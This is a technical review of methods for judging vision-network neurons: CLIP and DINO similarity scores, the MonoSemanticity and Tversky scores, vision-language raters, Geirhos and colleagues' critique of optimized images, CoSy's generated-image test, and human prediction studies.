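People would have to judge the same sets to show whether the encoder or the images are at fault. If people can tell the single-class sets from the mixed ones and CLIP can't, the in-distribution argument is right about those images. If people can't either, the images are too poor for anyone to compare, and a better encoder wouldn't help. If both can, there is little reason to avoid using CLIP on optimized images.

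*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) measures how much more alike a feature's top samples are than the same number of random samples. When this measure is applied to optimized images, the random samples should be images optimized for other units by the same method. If they were photographs instead, a checkerboard pattern that appears in every optimized image would count as evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

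The experiment is practical because VITAL takes roughly 40 seconds per class image, or about 11 hours for 1,000 images. The natural next step would be to test neurons inside the network, because their pictures often show textures or parts of objects, which CLIP might handle differently from whole objects. The true number of features for these neurons is unknown, so human judgements would have to serve as the standard. The researcher could then check whether CLIP ranks the neurons in the same order as people, first with reference samples and then with optimized images.

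## How well CLIP and DINO judge real images

An ordinary photograph can be well within an encoder's training distribution and still have an embedding that doesn't help judge a neuron. To be useful here, the encoder must place images close together when they share the property the neuron responds to, but it may group them by some other property instead.

### Dog ears and toy windmills

Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP separates the top crops for neuron 271 of ResNet-50 into dog ears and toy windmills, though the neuron seems to respond to the triangular shapes in both. A score based on CLIP distances would therefore make a neuron with one feature look as if it had two. Neuron 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a point, but CLIP appeared to group its crops by the object they showed, such as a dog.

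Captions mention dogs far more often than triangles, so it is not surprising that CLIP, which learned from them, does worst on abstract features.

The example led Dreyer and colleagues to ask whether a neuron's pictures should be sorted by how they look or by how the studied network processes them. I think that depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether people could name the neuron's feature needs a measure of which pictures people find alike, but one who wants to split or edit the neuron needs to know whether the network produces the activation in the same way for both kinds of picture.

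Human judgements of similarity can change too. Most people would probably call a dog's ear and a windmill different, then accept that they are alike once someone pointed out the triangles. The triangle explanation is itself a guess from looking at crops. A researcher could test it by running pictures of other triangular objects, such as sails and pizza slices, through the network. If these activated neuron 271 strongly, CLIP's split would be a mistake. If only ears and windmills did, the neuron might be polysemantic.

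### The MonoSemanticity Score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Mateusz Pach and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence on how encoders compare with people at judging images. Its MonoSemanticity Score weights images by activation instead of using a fixed number of top images.

Let $\tilde a_n$ be the neuron's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the set is 0 and the highest is 1. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The score is the weighted average

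$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose there are four images: two dogs with a similarity of 0.9, a maze with a similarity of 0.1 to each dog, and a blank wall. A neuron with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 responds only to the dogs and scores 0.9. If its activation for the maze rises to 0.5, the two dog-maze pairs get weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and the score falls to about 0.48.

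The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. It would give 0.12 for the neuron that responds only to dogs and 0.135 for the mixed one, which ranks them in the wrong order. Its scores could also never reach 1, because the lowest activation is always rescaled to 0. The paper describes a weighted average and reports scores of up to 1.00, so the researchers almost certainly used the version above.

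### Agreement with human choices

Pach and colleagues calculated the score with DINOv2 and, as a check, with CLIP. They then showed people 1,000 pairs of neurons, many of them sparse autoencoder features, representing each neuron by the 16 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. The 71 participants chose which set of photographs looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

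The majority chose the neuron with the higher DINOv2 score 79.0% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

| Difference in DINOv2 score | Pairs | DINOv2 agrees with people | CLIP agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

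(The main text gives 93.5% instead of 100% for the last row.) Over all 1,000 pairs, the appendix figures work out to about 81% for each encoder, so CLIP and DINOv2 seem about equally good as substitutes for people on ordinary photographs.

The overall agreement figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose pairs of features to cover the whole range of score differences, whereas two features picked at random usually have fairly similar scores. In one of their autoencoders, the scores had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so a typical difference would be about 0.2. Agreement was around 70% for differences near 0.2 and barely better than chance for differences below 0.1.

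The study also doesn't settle the problem of neuron 271. It asked people about sets "focused on the same thing", which encourages them to look for a shared object, so they might well have given neuron 271 a low rating for the same reason CLIP did.

### Why the score fails for ordinary neurons

The MonoSemanticity Score hardly distinguishes between ordinary neurons. Pach and colleagues applied it to the neurons of a large CLIP model. With DINOv2 as the judge, the best and worst neurons in each layer they tested both scored 0.01. With a smaller CLIP model as the judge, the scores ranged only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

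The likely reason is the weighting. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero for most images, so the few images that activate it get nearly all the weight. Many ordinary neurons instead have activations spread around a middle value. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for 100 images and 0.5 for another 49,900. Pairs within the top 100 then make up less than 0.002% of the total weight, so the score would barely change whether those images were identical or unrelated.

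Part of the large gap between sparse autoencoder features and ordinary neurons may therefore come from differences in how often they activate rather than in how similar their top images are. For a neuron like those in *PURE*, comparing only the top images is more informative, although it misses anything in the middle of the activation range.

### Each encoder has its own baseline

Scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), Katarzyna Filus and Sebastian Pokuciński measured the average cosine similarity between photographs from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The average was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. Even unrelated photographs therefore have a fairly high similarity in CLIP.

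A simple rescaling illustrates how much this can matter. If $b$ is the encoder's average similarity, one can replace a score $s$ with

$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

so that an average pair gets 0 and an identical pair still gets 1. A score of 0.60 in CLIP becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. A score of 0.30 in DINOv3 becomes 0.23/0.93, or about 0.25. The feature with half the original score now comes out ahead.

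This rescaling is only an illustration, and Filus and Pokuciński don't use it. It assumes that an encoder's similarities are spread evenly between its average and 1, which may not be true.

Pach and colleagues scored the same features with two encoders, which allows a rough check. The features of one autoencoder averaged 0.62 with CLIP and 0.23 with DINOv2. Ordinary neurons scored 0.48 and 0.01, and these scores can serve as baselines because those neurons give some weight to nearly every image. If the scores are rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and the maximum is still 1, the autoencoder's averages become about 0.27 and 0.22, and most of the gap between the encoders disappears.

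A high baseline is a problem when a researcher compares scores from different encoders or applies a fixed threshold, such as calling every feature above 0.5 monosemantic. It matters much less when one encoder produces all the scores, so CLIP's scores could still match people's judgments about as often as DINOv2's did. The high baseline also doesn't explain the error on neuron 271, where CLIP placed two kinds of picture too far apart.

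### What CLIP and DINO respond to

The two encoders could agree with people equally often and still make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP responds more to objects and text, and DINO more to colours and styles. They also measured the difference with two small sets of test images. Each image in one set showed a different letter or digit, and the images in the other showed simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks.

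| Average similarity between images | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Different letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Different patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 |

A lower value means the encoder separates the images more. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP distinguishes characters better and DINO distinguishes patterns better. The result for characters is fairly convincing, but the difference for patterns is only 0.019, which a small difference between the models' baselines could explain.

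They also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO, but CLIP was much better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). DINO was slightly better on flowers.

These differences could raise or lower a neuron's score. If a neuron responds to any printed text, CLIP may place crops with different words further apart than DINO does, which would make the neuron look less monosemantic. If a neuron responds to a single model of car, DINO may place that model close to other cars, so the DINO score would not show how specific the neuron is. DINO seems the better choice for a neuron that responds to a colour.

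All of this concerns the original DINO method. DINOv2 and DINOv3 may behave differently because they use additional training tasks and far more images. It is also unclear whether any DINO model would do better on neuron 271, because dog ears and toy windmills differ in colour and style as well as object type.

### A score without an outside encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge encoder. It works only for sparse autoencoder features, and it compares images by which other features they activate. A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two images, their similarity is

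$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

The numerator counts the features that both images activate, and the other two terms in the denominator count those that only one image activates. The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which gives the number of shared features divided by the number active on either image. A feature's score is the average of this value over pairs of images that activate it.

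For example, one photograph of a bird might activate features for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another might activate wings, beaks, feathers and branches. They share three of five features, so their similarity is 0.6. If a photograph of a sailing boat activates the "wings" feature too, along with sails, water and sky, it shares only two of six features with the first bird, and their similarity is 0.33.

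The Tversky score agreed well with the MonoSemanticity Score when the features and the judge embeddings both came from DINOv3, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Some of the disagreements seem to favour the Tversky score. One DINOv3 feature responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to animals, textures, boats and food. Both had MonoSemanticity Scores of about 0.3, with the more mixed feature slightly higher, while their Tversky scores were 0.12 and 0.05.

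Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict how useful the features are. They trained a classifier on each autoencoder's features, removed the features that mattered most for a class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. If features are monosemantic, removing a few should do more damage. With four features removed, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the damage was:

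| Features from | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better for CLIP, where the baseline is highest, but not for the other two models. Each correlation uses only 18 autoencoders, which differ in size and in how many features can be active. Those settings could affect both the scores and the damage.

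The Tversky score also depends on context, because it rates a feature as coherent if the images that activate it have other features in common. A feature for triangles would probably score badly, since photographs of a dog and a windmill can both contain triangles but share little else. The score uses no outside encoder, which removes the encoder's baseline but not the problem with neuron 271.

### The studied network as its own judge

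Another option is to compare images using the network that contains the neuron. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this to evaluate a method that splits a neuron into several subunits. The method groups the neuron's top activations by what the layer below contributed, as *PURE* does. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their activations add up exactly to the neuron's original activation.

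Their coherence score uses the 100 images that most activate a unit. For each image, they take the studied network's own embedding, from before the split, at the position where the unit's activation is highest. The score is the average cosine similarity between these embeddings, weighted by activation as in the MonoSemanticity Score.

Comparing images by the studied network's own embeddings avoids the question of whether the images are in-distribution for a separate encoder. It also comes closer to measuring similarity as the network treats it. This method would suit Park and colleagues' microscope images, which may all have similar CLIP embeddings. Taking the embedding at a single position reduces the influence of the background without cropping.

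The drawback is a risk of circularity. An ordinary neuron is one of the dimensions of the embedding, so images that activate it strongly are already alike in that dimension. For example, if the first number is the neuron's activation, two images with embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have a cosine similarity of 9/25, or 0.36, even though they have nothing else in common. The effect should usually be much smaller with hundreds of dimensions, but could still be large for a neuron with unusually high activations.

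Bağcı and colleagues found a related problem when they tested other ways to build the subunits. Two variants grouped images directly by their embeddings in the studied network and used the centres of the groups as new features. These variants had higher coherence scores than DUNE, as expected, because the score measures closeness in the same embedding space. But DUNE did better when vision-language models judged the images and on a test of how well a single concept predicts each unit's activation.

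The network's own embeddings can also hide a mixture that a person would notice. If a layer places dogs and mazes close together, a neuron that responds to both will get a high score. The score may accurately reflect how the network treats them, but it would not help someone trying to describe the neuron's feature in words.

### Vision-language models as raters

The DUNE study used three vision-language models, which accept images and answer in text, as judges. Each saw two grids of nine top images and chose the more coherent one. Because such models can favour one position, the researchers repeated every comparison with the grids swapped and took the majority answer. The models' instructions defined a coherent unit as one whose images mostly share a nameable property, such as an object, a colour, a texture or a shape.

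Because the instructions mention shape, a model could in principle recognize neuron 271 as coherent. A researcher can also change the definition of "coherent" by rewriting the instructions, which isn't possible with a distance between embeddings.

The choice of judge made a real difference to the results. The study compared 12 sets of units from a DINOv2 model, including its original neurons. The table shows four of these sets, with all values as percentages. PCA and Semi-NMF are older methods that describe a layer's activations as combinations of a set of directions.

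| Units | Coherence in DINOv2's own space | Average similarity in CLIP | Comparisons won with the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 59.9 | 42.8 |
| PCA | 33.0 | 62.8 | 53.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 55.9 | 78.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 68.0 | 66.9 |

Semi-NMF ranked first of all 12 with the vision-language models, but its CLIP score was lower than that of the original neurons. PCA scored higher than the original neurons in CLIP but lower in DINOv2's own space. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of images, since the vision-language models were given nine per unit, while the CLIP comparison used 30 and the coherence score used 100. Even so, a paper's conclusion about which method works best could depend on which of these measures it reported.

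A vision-language model also relies on an image encoder, like those discussed above, so when used as a rater it may miss whatever its encoder misses. Liu and colleagues built two such models that differed only in their encoder. The model with CLIP correctly answered 47.5% of questions about text in images, compared with 40.0% for the model with DINO. The two performed about equally on most other tasks.

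*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small blind study in which four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated synthetic pictures for 100 sparse autoencoder features. The pictures came from three methods, and the people and both models gave the highest scores to the same one. This is some evidence that the models agree with people, but raters can agree on the best of three methods and still disagree about many individual features.

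Larger sets of human judgements are available for checking automated raters. Pach and colleagues planned to release their 1,000 comparisons for this purpose. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* provides more than 130,000 responses, each with the person's choice, confidence and reaction time. That paper also suggests that developers could train networks to score well on a predictor learned from these responses. Any bias in the predictor would then affect the network. For example, training a network to score well on a CLIP-based measure could discourage neurons like 271, even if detecting triangles were useful to the network.

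## Does the studied network treat synthetic images as it treats real ones?

The studied network learned from photographs, as a judge encoder does, so unusual images may be a problem for both. An optimized image might activate a neuron through patterns that play almost no part when the network processes a photograph. The image would still be good evidence of what activates the neuron most strongly, but a poor guide to what the neuron does with ordinary input.

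### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested Inception-V1 for this problem. They used the standard method from *Feature Visualization* to make optimized images for the output units, each of which stands for a known class. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers, such as units for paws, as photographs of cats do.

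They compared the activations in each layer using Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ activations without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of activation $i$ for the two images. Suppose a layer has four activations. One photograph of a cat gives (8, 5, 2, 1) and another gives (9, 4, 3, 1). The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. An optimized image gives (20, 1, 6, 3), and its correlation with either photograph is 0.4. Only the order counts, so an optimized image doesn't lose points just because its activations are all much higher.

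Photographs of the same class aren't perfectly correlated either, and photographs of different classes have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore scaled the results between these two baselines:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{optimized}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{optimized}}$ compares optimized images with photographs of their own class. The other two terms compare photographs of the same class and photographs of different classes. If those correlations are 0.30 and 0.20, a correlation of 0.22 for the optimized images gives a score of 0.2.

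The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used ten random classes, ten optimized images for each class, and a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an optimized image for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected there because the images were optimized to activate the output units. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can still come from different paths. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

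Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but they object that the difference persists in layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

Bladon and Bent are similarly cautious about their optimized face. They don't take the strong predicted response to mean that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

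### Other reasons for a low score

Geirhos and colleagues used two more sets of photographs to test whether optimized images score badly only because they are unfamiliar. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO has only objects outside those classes. In both sets, activations for photographs of the same class were far more similar to each other than activations for optimized images were to those for ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that either unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low scores, or optimized images are much less familiar to the network than NINCO photographs are.

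This is a useful control, but it compares photographs with other photographs from the same set. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer match, because a drawing can illustrate a cat without having the lighting or texture of a photograph. If drawings also scored near zero in the early and middle layers, a low score wouldn't be enough to show that an optimized image is uninformative.

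The test may also penalize an image for leaving things out. Many photographs of cows also contain grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, although its class is "cow". A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass their test and still give the wrong idea of the unit. A picture of grass alone would be a better explanation, but it might score lower because it lacks everything else that the photographs have in common. The strength of optimized images is supposed to be that they separate what activates a unit from what usually appears with it.

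Position could also contribute to the gap, because the comparison uses every activation in a layer and its place in the grid. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while an optimized image may repeat an eye or a paw all over the frame. Averaging each channel over its grid before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

The scaling also makes some scores sensitive to small changes in the correlation. If the two baselines in an early layer are only 0.02 apart, a change of 0.01 in the correlation moves the score by 0.5. The researchers excluded layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers, which helps. It still makes sense to give the middle layers more weight than the earliest ones, where photographs of the same class may have little in common.

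Even if none of these explanations holds, the result covers only the output units of one network, published in 2015, and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The test is also harder to apply to hidden neurons, because they have no assigned class. A researcher could replace the class photographs with a neuron's reference samples, but a polysemantic neuron's samples may have little in common.

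A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the test on a newer network, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest match is *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which concerns feature attribution, the task of finding which parts of an image affect the output. It alters an image and checks, layer by layer, whether the activations stay close to the original's. It also intervenes separately on the network, because similar activations alone don't establish that the output depends on the same things.

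An intervention would strengthen the test of optimized images too. For example, a researcher could find the channels in a middle layer that photographs of cats activate, set all the others to zero, and remeasure how strongly an optimized image activates the "cat" unit. If the activation barely fell, the optimized image would be activating the unit mostly through the same channels as the photographs, however differently the rest of the layer responded. If it fell sharply, the conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues would be much harder to dispute.

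### Two neurons with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general argument, which would apply even if a network processed optimized images exactly like photographs. Activation maximization finds the input with the highest activation, but we can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point.

Consider two neurons with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad g(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

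| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons $f$ and $g$ both have an activation of 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, and their activations always stay within that range. If $x$ measures how closely an image resembles an ideal dog, $f$ stays at 0 up to $x = 0.5$, where $g$ has already reached 1. A researcher who knows only the two extreme inputs and their activations cannot tell the neurons apart, so any single prediction for $x = 0.5$ will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

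(Each function is flat over half its range, so it reaches one of its extremes at many inputs. Tilting the flat parts slightly would make the extremes unique and hardly change the values in the middle.)

The theorem extends this to many kinds of function. The researcher gets the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and the two activations themselves. They may use any rule $p$ they like to predict the activation for other inputs. For every function in the class, there is another function $h$ in the same class that has the same extremes and for which

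$$\max_x |h(x) - p(x)| \ge \frac{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations guarantees an error no larger than this. So in the worst case, knowing which images produce the extremes doesn't help.

Geirhos and colleagues ask whether knowing more about the function would rescue the researcher. They consider predicting the activation exactly, predicting it approximately, and telling only whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The answers for exact and approximate prediction are the same:

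| What the researcher knows about the function | Can predict the activation? | Can tell which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
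| It is convex, so it never curves downwards | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two functions in the example are simple enough that we can settle several rows at once. Both are piecewise linear and increasing, and a very small network can compute either.

A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is strict. If the function can rise by at most 1 for each unit of $x$, it has to be the straight line from 0 to 1. If it can rise by 2, both $f$ and $g$ are possible. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the pixels can change the output a great deal, suggest that image networks don't come close to meeting a strict limit. Convexity helps a little, because the theorem then guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half.

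The row for weighted sums is the most surprising. Suppose one unit calculates $x_1 + 6x_2$ and another $6x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs ranging from 0 to 1. Both units have their minimum activation, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 7, at (1, 1), but for the input (1, 0) the first gives 1 and the second gives 6.

If the optimization instead limits the length of the input, the best inputs are about (0.16, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.16), which reveal the different weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty during optimization could similarly make predictions reliable for weighted sums. But most neurons in a deep network aren't weighted sums of the pixels, so this doesn't make the method reliable in general.

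The row for trained networks is less damning than it sounds, because it covers networks trained on any data, including data invented to produce the counterexample. The theorem doesn't establish how often training on ImageNet produces pairs of neurons like $f$ and $g$. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could learn.

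The formula also measures the largest error over all possible inputs, so one strange image could make that error large even if the rule is right about every photograph. In the example, though, $f$ and $g$ differ by at least 0.5 across the middle half of the range, so the problem isn't confined to a single input.

A real researcher has more information than the theorem assumes, such as several varied images and some experience of what neurons tend to detect, and could still make good predictions for many actual neurons. The theorem shows that the extremes alone can't guarantee such predictions.

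If the theory is a useful guide, neurons that are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 that already had human interpretability scores. They started from each unit's top photographs, optimized them further, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to have higher scores (the correlation between turning and score was −0.36). The relationship was weaker over the full 512 steps, and another measure of linearity showed no relationship. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

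### Reference samples are extremes too

Real images pass the layer-by-layer test almost automatically, because they are its standard. That is an advantage if the worry is that the network handles the picture unusually. But a misleading photograph of a train on tracks also passes, so passing is weak evidence that a picture explains the neuron.

Geirhos and colleagues say that the theorem could also be extended to reference samples, the top images from a dataset, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and behave quite differently nearby. They sketch this extension but don't prove it in the same detail.

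We can only infer how far it weakens the case for reference samples. The neuron for snow and dog-like animals poses the same problem as $f$ and $g$, because its top images leave out the middle of the activation range.

The search for the top images also gives the researcher the neuron's activation on every other image in the dataset. Adding images from the middle of the activation range leaves far fewer functions that fit the evidence. The researcher would still not know how the neuron responds to images unlike any in the dataset.

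This problem is harder to fix with optimization. An image can be optimized to produce half the maximum activation, but a huge number of very different images will usually produce that value, and most of them may not look like anything recognizable. A dataset limits the choice to images that someone had a reason to take.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore ideas about a neuron, but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, including dataset samples. They add that someone who can alter the network can make both kinds of image misleading while barely changing the network's ordinary behaviour.

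### Should an explanation cover every input?

Most of these criticisms assume that an explanation of a neuron should describe how it responds to natural images. One can reasonably reject that assumption, because a neuron has an activation for every possible input and a network in use will receive images that its developers never collected. On this view, an explanation that holds only for familiar photographs is incomplete, and it should also cover the unusual path through the network by which an optimized image activates the neuron.

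Bai and colleagues test candidate descriptions of neurons on newly generated images, which partly fits this view. They generate the images to separate neurons that detect a concept from those that only seem to because of coincidences in the dataset. They would have less reason to rule out those coincidences if an explanation had to cover only the original dataset.

They also tested whether descriptions carry over to other datasets. They described the neurons in a late layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, then took class names from three other datasets. For each class, they picked the neuron with the closest description and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest. A score of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

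| Classes from | MILAN | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Places365 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The descriptions carried over moderately well. But these datasets consist of photographs, some of them very small, so they differ only slightly from the network's usual input. The test doesn't show that a description can also cover optimized images.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a broad explanation can include concepts irrelevant to the network's task. Bai and colleagues described neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to classify satellite images by land cover, using each neuron's top images from a mixture of satellite images and everyday photographs. About 42% of the neurons in one late layer had descriptions related to fishing. Removing all of them left the accuracy unchanged for each of the ten types of land cover. Removing the neurons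 described as pink or purple, about 30% of the layer, cut the average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%.

One plausible explanation is that the "fishing" neurons hardly respond to satellite images. Their descriptions might be correct for everyday photographs but irrelevant to the network's task. Those photographs were real but out of distribution for this network, so using real images doesn't by itself ensure that an explanation reflects how a network normally behaves.

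The best choice of images seems to depend on what the explanation is for. Satellite images are the place to start for someone who wants to know why a land-cover map is wrong. Optimized images are one way to look beyond them, which is worth doing to learn how the network could fail on unexpected input. In either case, the explanation should state which inputs it covers.

### Generated images as a test

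The studied network might also treat generated images differently from photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use such images to score verbal descriptions of neurons:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model, which produces a set of images. In most of the experiments there were 50 per description.
2. Run these images and a control set of real photographs through the studied network, and record the neuron's average activation over its grid for each.
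3. Compare the two sets of activations.

They use two scores. If $a$ runs over the $n$ control activations and $b$ over the $m$ activations for generated images, the first score is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a < b}{n\,m}$$

The AUC is the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image does. The second score is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose the control activations are 1, 2 and 3, and the generated images give 2.5 and 4. The generated image has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. The second score is (3.25 − 2) / 1 = 1.25.

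The method only works if the network responds to generated images much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this on four ImageNet classifiers. For 50 output units in each, they compared 50 generated images of the unit's class with real ones. The generated images activated the units slightly more, but the two distributions overlapped strongly. The difference may come from the prompt, which specified a realistic close-up and so probably produced large, clear, typical examples.

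They then compared the correct class names with randomly chosen ones:

| Network | AUC, correct | AUC, random | Second score, correct | Second score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

This is strong evidence that generated images of ordinary objects activate the right output units, but weaker evidence about hidden neurons, whose features can be hard to draw. MILAN, which tends to give descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", scored close to chance on most hidden neurons. Kopf and colleagues think the scores were low partly because the generator has difficulty with such phrases. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator failed to illustrate it.

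A good score can also be misleading, because it measures whether the described images activate the neuron but not whether other images do. For a neuron that responds to both dogs and mazes, generated images of dogs would activate it more than almost any control photograph, because few control photographs show mazes. The description "dog" would then get an AUC near 1 even though it omits the neuron's response to mazes.

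Kopf and colleagues compared activations only at the output, where optimized images also produce high activations. The layer-by-layer test would have to be run on generated images to show whether the network processes them as it does photographs. GoogLeNet is another name for the Inception-V1 design that Geirhos and colleagues studied, so the two experiments could be combined on a single network. Adding drawings of the same classes would also show how low a recognizable picture can score when it isn't a photograph.

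## Which pictures help people predict a neuron

An optimized image may teach a person something useful about a neuron even if the network processes the image in an unusual way. Researchers test this without a judge encoder, by showing people a neuron's pictures and asking them to predict how the neuron responds to new images. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 compared real and optimized pictures this way. The networks they used are old by current standards. All three used Inception-V1, which came out more than ten years ago.

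### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels of Inception-V1 with a forced-choice task. In each trial, one side of the screen shows reference images that strongly activate a single channel, and the other side usually shows images that activate it least. In the middle are two new ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the channel more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the right answer. Chance accuracy is 50%.

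Some trials used real photographs as references, and others used optimized images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Experiment | References | Correct with real images | Correct with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine most and nine least activating | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine most and nine least activating | 91% | 72% |
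| Second | One most activating | 73% | 65% |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reference pictures did little better than chance, so both kinds of picture helped. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and were surprised that they helped more than the optimized images.

Because half of all guesses are right, the raw percentages make the two kinds of picture look closer than they are. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses. If $k$ is the share of trials in which they know it, their accuracy is

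$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

An accuracy of 92% then means people knew the answer in 84% of trials, and 82% means they knew it in 64%. People also have hunches, so these are rough estimates.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With the full set of references, the gap grew from 10 percentage points in the first experiment to 19 in the second, because accuracy with optimized images fell while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. Extra references also helped more when they were photographs. A channel that responds to a photograph of a bird might be responding to the beak, the feathers or the sky, and eight more photographs can rule some of these out.

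Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Some found the optimized images exhausting to interpret. People who knew convolutional networks did about as well as people who didn't, with no significant difference, and both groups did better with photographs.

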